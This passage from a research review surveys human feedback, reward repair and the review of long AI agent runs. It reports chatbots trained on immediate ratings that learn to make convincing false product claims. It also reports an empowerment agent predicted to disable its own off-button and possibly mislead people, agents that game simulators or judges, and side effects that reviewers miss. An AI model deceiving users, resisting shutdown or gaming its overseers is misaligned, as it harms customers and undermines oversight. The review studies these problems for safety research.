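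The agent first trains on the hand-written reward. People then compare its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The method fits *g* to their choices. The agent then trains on the repaired reward, and the cycle repeats.

If the shortcut takes 4 steps and the corridor takes 6, the hand-written reward gives them returns of 6 and 4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person would choose the corridor with a probability of only 0.12. If people keep choosing it, the reward must be wrong. The method could fix this by adding points for walking along the corridor or subtracting points for driving through the meeting. It is biased towards subtracting, because the researchers expect most mistakes in hand-written rewards to be too generous. With 5 points off for the meeting, the shortcut has a return of 1 and the probability of choosing the corridor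 rises to 0.95. The method also penalises changes to runs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. Both the bias and the penalty weaken over time, so further comparisons can still correct a reward that is wrong in other ways.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks in which the hand-written reward leads to bad behaviour:

| Task | What goes wrong with the hand-written reward |
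|---|---|
| Choosing pandemic restrictions | It ignores the political cost of lockdowns, so strict rules stay in place when few people are infected |
| Giving insulin to a diabetes patient | It puts the cost of treatment first, at the expense of the patient's health |
| Controlling self-driving cars on a motorway | It rewards average speed, so the cars block the on-ramp |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Standing at the sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered, so the agent doesn't water them all |

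After two corrections, the repaired reward produced much better behaviour than any other method on three of the tasks, and tied with the best of them on the traffic task. The other methods included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the special restrictions. By the end, the method had matched or beaten all of them on every task, and its agents did better than the reference policy. It also worked when the reference policy acted at random. However, each result comes from only three training runs, and on the insulin task the agent eventually got worse if it trained too long on the final reward.

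A program made all the choices because, the researchers say, paying experts for so many comparisons would have cost too much. The program used the true reward over the complete run and made errors at the rates given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so it could compare two insulin treatments of 5,760 steps as easily as two short clips. A doctor would need some way of seeing which treatment went better, and might make mistakes that don't follow the formula. How many comparisons this method would save with real people is an open question.

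### Planning from comparisons without a reward

The methods so far assume that some reward, known or not, explains what people want. Their preferences don't always allow this. Suppose a robot can drive in three modes, and people prefer whichever of two modes is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Mode | Speed | Quietness | Battery use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
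| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

People then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these choices, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. A group can produce such a circle by majority vote even if every member's own preferences are consistent.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, plan directly from such comparisons. Each comparison is between two moments, where a moment is one action in one state. A number *M*(*x*, *y*) says how strongly people prefer moment *x* to moment *y*, and is negative if they prefer *y*. The person doesn't have to say what either moment leads to. The planner instead works out the share of time $d_\pi(x)$ that a policy π spends on each moment in the long run. A policy is optimal if, for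 every rival policy π′,

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{y} d_\pi(x)\,d_{\pi'}(y)\,M(x,y) \;\ge\; 0$$

If we draw one random moment from the optimal policy's behaviour and one from any rival's, people will on average like the optimal policy's moment at least as much. The researchers call a task with this goal a *Markov decision contest*. A robot that always drives in mode A loses the contest to one that always drives in mode C. If all three preferences are equally strong, no rival can beat a robot that spends a third of its time in each mode. When the preferences come from a reward, so that *M*(*x*, *y*) is the difference between two rewards, the optimal policy is the one with the highest average reward.

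Their algorithm for finding such a policy works in rounds. In each round, it lets the robot act, then scores each moment by how much people prefer it, on average, to the moments in the robot's recent behaviour. It uses these scores as a temporary reward, estimating the long-run total for each action and making actions with higher totals more likely. If the robot mostly drives in mode A, mode C gets a high score and the robot shifts towards it. Mode B then gets a high score, and later mode A again. Because the policies may keep cycling in this way, the algorithm returns a policy that reproduces the average behaviour over all the rounds.

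Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy need not depend on the past, although it may have to choose actions at random. They also prove that a computer can find such a policy exactly in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, as with ordinary rewards. For larger tasks, a bound on the algorithm's error halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

Like Marklund and Van Roy's theorem, these proofs don't cover tasks in which the robot can end up either finished or broken for ever. A planner that needs to weigh rare disasters also needs answers about how much people prefer one moment to another, as well as which one they prefer. Suppose *M* comes from how often people choose one moment over another, and everybody prefers a quick step to a slow one and a slow step to a fall. Both preferences then have the maximum strength of 0.5. A policy with 95% quick steps and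 5% falls beats a policy with only slow steps by 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45, however terrible a fall is.

The researchers compared their algorithm with an earlier one on 13 simulated robot tasks, most of them up to 2,048 steps long. The preferences came from the task's usual reward in 11 tasks and were circular in the other two, as when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers conclude that their algorithm learns significantly more efficiently, but they summarise the evidence more modestly, saying that its confidence interval was above the earlier algorithm's or overlapped with it on 12 of the 13 tasks. No people gave preferences, so the experiments don't show whether a person can judge a single moment of a robot's walk without thinking about whether it is about to fall.

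### Keeping many goals within reach

At the extreme of this division of labour, the planner asks people nothing about what they want. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an agent that considers many goals a person might have and tries to keep them within her reach. By their measure, she has 2 bits of power if she can certainly get to any of four rooms, and 0 if each attempt works only half the time. In a small grid world, a robot trained this way fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where she wanted to go. The main objection is that such an agent may protect a person's future options even when this goes against what she wants now. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) predict from their theory that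 the robot will usually disable a button that destroys it, because she would permanently lose its help. The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other if this made their goals easier to reach. Heitzig and Potham list these effects themselves, and warn that a "convenient" but inaccurate world model could lead to wishful thinking about what people are able to do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that an assistant trained to increase one simulated user's options can reduce those of a bystander. Heitzig and Potham's measure includes everyone and gives extra weight to those with the least power, but they haven't tested it with real people.

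## Can people judge after they have seen the consequences?

A designer can ask for the judgement once the person knows how things turned out, instead of leaving the forecast to a planner. This matters most when the agent gives advice, because an agent such as a shopping chatbot can persuade a rater to misjudge the consequences. A rater may also misjudge where the delivery robot is heading, but not because the robot persuaded her.

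Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. A truthful chatbot tells her so and she buys nothing, which is worth 0 to her. Another chatbot falsely tells her that one of them has 8K. She buys it, expecting it to be worth 1, and it turns out to be worth −1. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she'll prefer the false answer with probability 0.73 if she compares the two conversations right after the purchase, and 0.27 if she compares them after unpacking the television.

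Her feedback can still reward a false claim even if she is suspicious of it. If she thinks the claim is true with probability *q*, she expects the purchase to be worth *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. She buys if *q* is above one half and otherwise keeps her money, so by her own estimate the false answer never leaves her worse off than the truthful one. Training on her immediate feedback therefore favours whatever makes the claim more convincing.

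### Taking the forecast out of the rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to remove this incentive by showing people the consequences before they give feedback. RLHS stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation". In slightly simplified notation, let *x* be the chatbot's reply, *a*(*x*) what the person does after reading it, and *U*(*s*, *a*) how well that works out for her if the state of the world is *s*. Feedback before and after the consequences then corresponds to

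$$\text{foresight value} = \sum_s b(s \mid x)\,U\big(s,a(x)\big), \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \sum_s P(s)\,U\big(s,a(x)\big)$$

Here *b*(*s* | *x*) is what the person believes after reading the reply, and *P*(*s*) is the probability given by a *world model*, a program that predicts outcomes. A reply can raise the foresight value just by making the customer more optimistic, even if she would have bought the same television anyway, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading her to a better purchase.

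This works only if the world model's belief doesn't depend on the reply, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The problem also differs from that of raters who see only part of the events, because the customer can read the whole conversation and still misjudge what she will find in the box.

Letting thousands of people live with the results of bad advice would be slow, expensive and ethically doubtful. RLHS therefore simulates what each person would do with the advice and what would happen as a result.

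### Training on simulated purchases

Liang and colleagues trained small language models (Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B) to advise on purchases, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, each case had three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had the product list, which sometimes left a feature unspecified, but the customer had to ask. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided which product to buy, if any, and chose the shop whose service it preferred. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons to train each chatbot on each task.

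With *immediate feedback*, the simulated customer compared the shops without learning how the purchases turned out. With *partial hindsight*, it first learned part of the result, such as whether the product it bought met its requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, it first received all the available information, including facts about the products it hadn't bought.

The researchers used these comparisons to train the chatbot in two ways. In the online method, PPO, they fitted a reward model to the comparisons and used it to score new replies that the chatbot wrote during training. In the offline method, DPO, they trained the chatbot directly on a fixed set of comparisons.

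They then measured the customer's satisfaction, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and the true utility of the purchase. An unsuitable product counted as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable product counted as the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so it scored 1 if it was the cheapest. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Feedback used in training | Rating, DPO | True utility, DPO | Rating, PPO | True utility, PPO |
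|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

A rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 on the original 1-to-5 scale, yet a true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. Immediate feedback did significantly more harm with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because a chatbot that keeps writing new replies has more chances to find a convincing false one. On restaurants and courses, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback improved true utility.

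The effects extended beyond the training tasks. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots only on shopping and tested them with a set of questions that measures how often a model makes things up. The average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

These experiments are an easy case for hindsight, because the "consequence" was usually a fact already on the chatbot's product list. Anyone who compared the replies with the list would have caught the same false claims without simulating a purchase. The results clearly show what happens when feedback rewards an unchecked promise, but they are weaker evidence about advice whose results nobody can look up.

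### What partial hindsight leaves out

An example from the paper shows why it matters which consequences a person sees. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B have them and cost $950 and $770. Option C costs $584, but the list doesn't show whether it has them. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that only A was suitable, so the customer bought A.

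The second customer gets a dishwasher that meets her requirement. If she learns only this, she has no reason to complain, although she paid $180 more than necessary and her purchase has a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. She would have to learn about option B to notice what the chatbot left out. Partial hindsight therefore discourages false claims about the product a person buys more than it discourages silence about the alternatives.

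In real life, people mostly have partial hindsight. A patient finds out how her treatment went, but not how the other treatment would have gone. A simulator can show both outcomes, provided that it predicts the results of the option not chosen as accurately as those of the option chosen.

### Two hundred people at a simulated shop

Liang and colleagues also tested chatbots on 200 people recruited online. They randomly assigned each person to one of ten shopping scenarios and one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product,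 which the researchers counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. Afterwards, satisfaction with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point. Its users' immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the true utility of their purchases. The immediate ratings from the other chatbot's users did, so forecasts can be informative when the adviser is truthful.

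The differences in true utility and later ratings were large (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for each). But the tests treated all participants as independent, although groups of ten saw the same prewritten replies from the same chatbot. The study is therefore strong evidence about these ten scenarios but weaker evidence about the chatbots in general.

The participants also never owned a television. They finished the study in about five minutes and learned from a sentence on a screen whether the product had 8K, but not whether they would enjoy it. The toolbar experiments by Hui and Boutilier suggest that people who imagine a result may value it differently from people who experience it. Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing new, so a chatbot wouldn't have received worse ratings for talking people out of a good purchase.

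Before relying on a model to simulate a customer, Liang and colleagues compared its answers with people's in ten other scenarios. Thirty people chose between two shops in each scenario, and the model always chose the same shop as the majority. But many of the 30 could have disagreed with the majority, and the comparison doesn't show that the model reacts to disappointment as people do.

### Asking again after two days

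In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, to find out whether judgements also change in ordinary use. BITE detects when someone asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, and invites her to rate the conversation. It then checks her Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. When a hotel confirmation arrives, for example, BITE shows her the earlier conversation and asks whether she would now rate it differently. She can also choose to share the websites she visited in between.

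Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how many ratings changed:

| Rating | Went up | Went down | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

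Every change in clarity was downward, so the p-value would have been far smaller if the test had counted each rating separately. The test presumably compared each person's average instead, and eight people are too few for firm conclusions. Only the change in trust was significant, and it wouldn't be after a standard correction for testing five ratings.

The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant had asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and confidently passed the answer on to colleagues. A colleague replied that the policy no longer existed, and the participant lowered the rating. Another participant followed a recipe and needed YouTube to understand it, though this conversation wasn't among those rated through BITE. Some people changed their ratings after checking other sources, without acting on the advice.

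The study had no comparison group that rated the same conversations twice with no related event in between. Such a group would be useful because people also change their answers when nothing has happened, as the repeated comparisons of chatbot answers showed. Asking someone whether she would now answer differently may also encourage her to change her answer. An email on the right topic doesn't prove that she followed the advice or that the advice caused what happened next.

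Gebreegziabher and colleagues propose adding such later ratings to developers' tests, alongside records of what people did. They didn't train a model on the ratings, and whether their proposal would produce better assistants remains untested.

### When people don't regret bad advice

A much larger study found that people often approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, using software that summarises conversations while protecting users' privacy. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the assistant's, or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

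In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the idea that immediate approval can reward bad advice, but the researchers had no later ratings from the same people for comparison. They also note that some users may want to leave decisions to the assistant.

In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives. Many soon regretted it, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me". Users would probably have given lower ratings after sending these messages than before.

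In about 50 other cases, users came to believe, for example, that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most continued to believe it. They didn't see these losses as the result of bad advice, so a later rating could have been as high as the first. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so they may have missed people who changed their minds later. Still, delaying the rating helps only if later events show users that they were wrong.

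### Good decisions with bad luck

People who know the outcome can also judge a decision unfairly. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result was due to luck. For example, a chatbot may recommend the most reliable television on the market, and a customer who gets one of the few that break may blame the chatbot.

Luck can mislead the learner even if the person judges every outcome correctly. Suppose the delivery robot falls on 1 in 5 trips along the short route beside the stairwell. The short route returns 2.4 on average and the safe route returns 4. A person watches one complete trip on each route and compares them. In 80% of cases, the short trip returns 8, and she prefers it with probability 0.98. In the other 20%, the robot falls and she almost certainly prefers the safe trip. Overall, she chooses the short route about 79% of the time.

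If the learner attaches these choices to the routes, as RLHS attaches a customer's choice to the chatbot's advice, it estimates that the short route is 1.3 points better, when it is actually 1.6 points worse. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't correct the error, because each choice shows which trip went better and hardly reflects how bad the fall was.

Accurate scores for single trips would solve the problem, since they would average 2.4 and 4 for the two routes. But on a rating scale, a fall may get the same lowest score as a very slow delivery. A simulator could show her the results of 100 trips on each route, much as researchers have used sampled continuations in control tasks. She would no longer need to guess how often the robot falls, but she would still have to decide whether 20 falls outweigh the time saved on the other 80 trips. People found this kind of trade-off difficult in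 the experiments with lotteries.

The shopping experiments hardly tested this, because whether a television has 8K is a matter of fact, not judgement. Luck may have affected the results of the BITE study, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues say they can't separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that the result was obvious.

### Can the chatbot exploit the simulator?

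Liang and colleagues expect some errors in the world model but argue that these errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no incentive to cause them. They also tested a weaker simulator by using the chatbot's own small model to predict the outcomes. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

This answers the worry about deception, but the simulator's errors can do harm even if the chatbot can't influence them. If the simulator always assumes that a television with no stated resolution has 8K, a customer who sees only the simulated result will approve, and training will teach the chatbot to recommend such televisions.

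The simulated customer is a more difficult case. It has to read the conversation, because advice works by changing what the customer does. The chatbot might learn wording that leads a language model to the right product but means little to a person. Something similar happened in Farquhar and colleagues' loan task when a copy of the model supplied the approval. The study with 200 people is somewhat reassuring, since real customers also made better purchases with the chatbot trained on hindsight.

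MONA and RLHS give opposite advice about when to judge. In MONA, the overseer judges an action before its results are in, to keep the agent from setting up later mistakes. RLHS delays judgment until the results are known, to keep the chatbot from raising false hopes. A designer worried about both problems could use hindsight to teach overseers which forecasts tend to be wrong, and still ask them to approve new actions in advance. Neither group has tested this combination.

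### What if the advice changes the person?

The theory behind RLHS treats a person's preferences as fixed, but a conversation can change them. Suppose the chatbot persuades the customer that she doesn't need 8K, and she buys a cheaper television and is happy with it. The advice was good if she sits too far from the screen to notice the difference. But the chatbot may have talked her out of a sensible requirement only because it had no suitable product to sell, and her later satisfaction wouldn't reveal this.

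A designer could record what a user wants before the conversation and judge the result by that, as the experiments do when they measure true utility. This would protect her from a chatbot that makes people easier to please, but it would also penalise a chatbot for teaching her something useful. Asking her both before and after would at least show when the two standards give different results. Liang and colleagues suggest adapting the simulation to each user's preferences and tolerance for risk, but this leaves open whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

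### How far must the consequences reach?

Liang and colleagues calculate how much a person can still miss after seeing *N* steps of consequences. The difference in value that she sees between two ways of advising her can deviate from the true difference by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor and the rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. To bring this limit down to 0.1, she would have to see 103 steps if γ is 0.95, 687 if it is 0.99 and about 9,200 if it is 0.999. If a step is a day, the last of these is 25 years. The formula also assumes that she judges everything she has seen correctly and that the simulator makes no mistakes.

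These are worst cases, in which the two futures remain as different as possible forever. Often the futures soon become alike, as with clips that end in the same state. If two televisions will both work for ten years, the customer has little left to predict once she knows their price and picture quality. But if one is likely to break in its third year, a simulation that ends with the unpacking leaves out the most important difference. She then has to forecast the breakdown herself, and the chatbot can again influence her forecast. So the simulation has to continue until any later differences between the options are too small to change her choice.

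When a company can't wait or simulate that long, it can use a *proxy*, an early measurement that tends to go with later satisfaction. For televisions, this might be whether the customer returns the set within 30 days. But people also keep bad televisions because returning them is a nuisance. A chatbot trained to reduce returns could learn to recommend sets that are awkward to send back, or to reassure buyers until the 30 days are over. The video recommender that aims for next month's subscriptions has a similar problem, since people also stay subscribed out of habit. To check a proxy, the company would have to follow some randomly chosen customers for much longer and see whether the chatbot with fewer returns also leaves them satisfied with their televisions.

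## What changes when the agent is a language model that works for hours?

The raters in the 2017 experiments watched clips of one or two seconds. Language-model agents can now complete tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or more. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures this by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. The figure gives an idea of how much work somebody would have to check, although it doesn't measure how long the agent itself runs.

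Checking an agent's work can take longer than doing the task. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that people need about two hours to annotate an agent's work on programming tasks that an experienced engineer would finish in about one. If the same ratio held for a 16-hour task, reviewing one run would take 32 hours and comparing two runs would take 64. The 700 comparisons that trained a simulated robot in 2017 would then take more than 20 years of full-time work. The ratio may be lower for longer tasks, but no plausible ratio would bring a comparison back to the three to five seconds it took in 2017. Comparing complete runs seemed the least demanding kind of judgement because the person only had to watch what happened, but people often can't do that when an agent works for hours.

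### Reading the record and foreseeing the results

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to rewrite the program that schedules its delivery robots. The agent works all day, changes 40 files and reports that every test passes. With enough time or a good search tool, a reviewer can find out from the record of its work whether it deleted a test that kept failing. She may also want to know whether the next engineer will be able to add a second building to the program, but the record doesn't contain that answer.

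In terms of the bootstrapped return, the first question is about the rewards within the segment and the second is about the value of its final state. Only the second was hard with short clips, but both are hard when an agent works for hours, and a method that helps with one may do nothing for the other. MONA's step-by-step approval makes each judgement smaller, but the overseer still has to follow hundreds of steps and forecast where each one leads. SP3O's language-model test avoided both difficulties by scoring only the toxicity of single sentences. Simulated hindsight helps with the second question, but Liang and colleagues' simulated customers only had to find out about a purchase, not maintain a program for years.

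### How long does review take, and do reviewers agree?

Pisupati and colleagues reduced the work of human review by having language models look for errors first. The models read 225 records of agents doing customer support or data analysis and flagged steps that seemed wrong. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, then judged whether each flag was correct, correctly placed but badly explained, or wrong. Checking the flags took about 20 minutes per record for customer support and 30 for data analysis. A full review would also include searching for errors the models had missed, a step the researchers skipped to save time.

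Creating reliable labels from scratch took much longer for *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 850 recordings of people doing computer tasks, averaging about 12 minutes each. The company that supplied the annotators reported spending 4 hours per recording on designing and carrying out the task, and another 3.15 hours on several rounds of review, or about 16 minutes of review per minute of recording. Even so, reviewers couldn't resolve their doubts about 327 of the recordings and excluded them as examples of success, although the people in them had been following their own instructions.

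Three other studies measured agreement between people, each on a different question. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), graduate students decided whether an agent had completed a task on a phone. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), software engineers and researchers compared two customer-service conversations on a single criterion: friendliness, clarity, or whether the agent resolved the customer's problem. They had to choose one conversation and say whether they were guessing, leaning or certain. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), three experts compared plans and programs for evaluating agents, rather than the agents' work itself. Two automated systems had written these plans and programs, and the experts didn't know which system had produced which.

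The table gives agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The studies used different versions of this scale, so small differences between their scores mean little. For the phone tasks, the only reported figure is that two people agreed 88.4% of the time. About half of the runs succeeded, so chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and correcting for this gives roughly 0.77.

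| Study | Question | Judged by several people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pisupati and colleagues | Was the model right to flag this step? | 15 records, 3 people each | 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues | Did the agent complete the task? | 931 records, 2–4 people each | About 0.77 |
| Chang and colleagues | Which conversation is better on this criterion? | 150 pairs, 3 people each | 0.35 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Which automated evaluation is better? | 40 pairs, 3 people each | 0.92 |

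People therefore agree fairly well on whether an agent completed a task and whether a flagged error is real, but much less on which of two conversations was better. Two people made the same choice in 67.6% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 0.545 where all three people were certain, but they were all certain on only 41 of the 150 pairs. Confidence ratings could therefore help a designer find the more reliable answers, but most pairs would not have one.

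The 0.92 from Zhou and colleagues shows that comparisons of complicated work can be reliable. But the differences in that study were unusually easy to see. One system wrote about six times as much code as the other, much of it never used, and the experts preferred the shorter evaluations in 79.5% of cases. Two competent agents working on the same program might differ much less.

None of these figures measures whether people agree about later effects. The graduate students only marked each run as a success or a failure, so two of them could agree that an agent booked the right table without considering whether it also shared the customer's phone number. In the scheduling example, ten reviewers could all agree that the tests pass but disagree about whether anybody will be able to maintain the code.

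### A finished task can still be wrong

Lù and colleagues designed their benchmark around work that looks finished but isn't what the user asked for. Annotators wrote two instructions that differed in one important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out each. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other, though nothing in it looks broken. In one of these failures, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, and the recording shows somebody drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the file without any trouble.

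The benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median length of 121 steps. The researchers sorted nearly all the failures into three categories:

| Category | What went wrong | What it takes to put right |
|---|---|---|
| Critical mistake | The main goal wasn't achieved | Doing the task again |
| Misunderstanding | A detail is wrong, but nobody outside the task is affected | A small correction |
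| Bad side effect | The goal was achieved, but an extra action caused cost, risk or exposure | Undoing the action, often with other people's help |

They then asked eleven language models to judge the recordings. GPT-5.5, which could search the record with software tools, did best on the harder part of the benchmark. It accepted 71.8% of the successes and rejected 90.0% of the failures, for an average of 80.9%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. On the easier part, GPT-5.5 scored 92.6%. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

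The models were worst at recognising side effects. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected the recording and named the right category for 77.7% of critical mistakes and 72.9% of misunderstandings, but for only 24.1% of side effects. No other model that used tools got above 12.1% on side effects. A model that rejected a recording for the wrong reason also counted as missing the category, so the models didn't necessarily accept all the rest.

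The low figure may be related to forecasting. A misunderstanding and a side effect can look alike on the screen, since in both the agent does something other than what the user asked. They differ in whether the action harms or burdens anyone afterwards. In another recording, the agent posts an update to a channel that everyone in the organisation reads, which the instruction hadn't asked for. To see why this is worse than a wrong colour, a judge has to think about who will read the message. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted this recording and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

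The benchmark is a limited guide to real agents. People made its recordings, so it doesn't cover agents that get stuck, repeat themselves or slowly lose track of the task. The researchers also didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed on the labels, so we don't know how well people would do on the same test.

### Asking about less of the work

If nobody can judge the whole record, a designer can ask people about one aspect of it, a list of requirements, or a shortened version. Each option gives people less to read but also hides something from them.

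Asking people about only one criterion can still require them to read a lot. Chang and colleagues created their pairs of conversations by instructing an agent to do well, acceptably or badly on one criterion. The majority preferred the conversation meant to be better in 90% of the judged pairs for friendliness, 68% for resolving the problem and 62% for clarity. Some of the mismatches may have arisen because the agent didn't follow its instructions. But friendliness is visible in almost any sentence, whereas judging whether a refusal was correct requires checking it against the company's rules, which run to more than 3,700 words for the telecom tasks.

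The answers also don't show how to combine the criteria. Somebody has to decide whether a friendly agent that gives the wrong refund is better than a rude one that gives the right refund. And if no criterion covers, say, protecting customers' data, nobody will mention it.

**Milestones and rubrics.** A milestone is a point the agent must reach on the way to its goal, and a rubric is a list of requirements for the work. Wang and colleagues tested a method in which a language model breaks the task into milestones, then checks the screenshots for each one. With five models, its verdicts matched people's 78–84% of the time. A simpler method gave the model the instruction, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots, and asked for one overall verdict. It matched people's verdicts more often with every model, at 85–91%. A language model had written the milestones, so lists written by people might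 work better.

A list of milestones also covers only what its writer thought of, a limit it shares with the planner that asks people only about listed results. An agent can reach every milestone and delete a folder on the way. In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by writing requirements for the agent's conduct as well as its results, and checking them against the complete record. In one test, a user asks an agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" with the card they used last time. Nobody has said who the product leads are, and there are several saved cards. The agent must notice this before it books, so a successful booking based on a guess fails the test. A bad early decision therefore counts even when the final result looks fine, but experts first had to think of the danger and approve the requirement.

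A good rubric can also lead to a poor measurement. When Zhou and colleagues asked a coding assistant to evaluate a travel-planning agent, the assistant wrote a program that searched the itineraries for 30 action words. A note that the museum was closed could score as well as a detailed plan for visiting it. Depending on the set-up, 35–75% of the evaluations that coding assistants wrote without special guidance relied at least partly on such word counts. In one case, the assistant had planned for experts to rate the work from 1 to 5.

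**Summaries and samples.** A reviewer can also read a shortened record. Wang and colleagues tested a method that uses a summary of the steps and the last screenshot, and it matched people's verdicts 83–89% of the time. They also compared ways of reducing the full set of screenshots at about the same cost. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 16 fairly sharp screenshots gave 91.2% accuracy and 192 blurred ones gave 86.6%, so leaving out most of the steps worked better for judging success than showing all of them unclearly.

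This may not hold when the error is hidden in the middle of a run. For the phone tasks, a method that used only the final screen and a description of its contents was still right 76–84% of the time. In a test by Lù and colleagues, a judge that had only the instruction and the final screenshot was right 49.1% of the time, no better than guessing. With a complete list of actions but no screenshots, it was right 57.7% of the time. Many failed phone runs probably end on a screen that is obviously wrong, while Lù and colleagues chose failures that look like successes.

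If the agent writes the summary itself, training can also teach it to write summaries that please the reader, much as the model in Farquhar and colleagues' loan task learned to signal nationality through its tone. Someone would have to check at least some summaries against the full records, without the agent being able to predict which ones.

### Can language models do the reviewing?

Most of these studies aim to have people check a language model's judgements on a sample, then let the model judge the rest. This works fairly well for simple success or failure. The best judge in Wang and colleagues' study matched people's final verdict in 90.9% of runs, about as often as two people agreed with each other before discussing their differences. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's verdicts with people's on 128 runs of a phone agent and found 89% accuracy. In the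 same study, having the model judge each screenshot separately made it more lenient but no better at telling good runs from bad ones.

Models are less reliable at explaining an error than at locating it. In Pisupati and colleagues' study, people agreed with the best model judge about where an error was about 88% of the time, but agreed with its explanation only about 65% of the time. Someone who used these explanations to correct an agent would often correct the wrong thing. Both figures cover only the steps that a judge flagged, so they don't measure how many errors the judge missed.

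Two judges with similar overall scores can have very different effects on training. In Lù and colleagues' harder tasks, Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 77.6% when it received the whole record at once, not far below GPT-5.5. But it accepted 93.8% of the successes and rejected only 61.5% of the failures. Suppose an agent finishes 100 pieces of work that are as hard to judge as these, and 20 have a hidden flaw. GPT-5.5 would accept about 57 good ones and 2 flawed ones, while Qwen would accept about 75 good ones and 8 flawed ones. Training on Qwen's choices would provide more examples but reward about four times as many flawed ones. Which judge is better depends on how much harm a flaw can do, which the accuracy scores don't measure.

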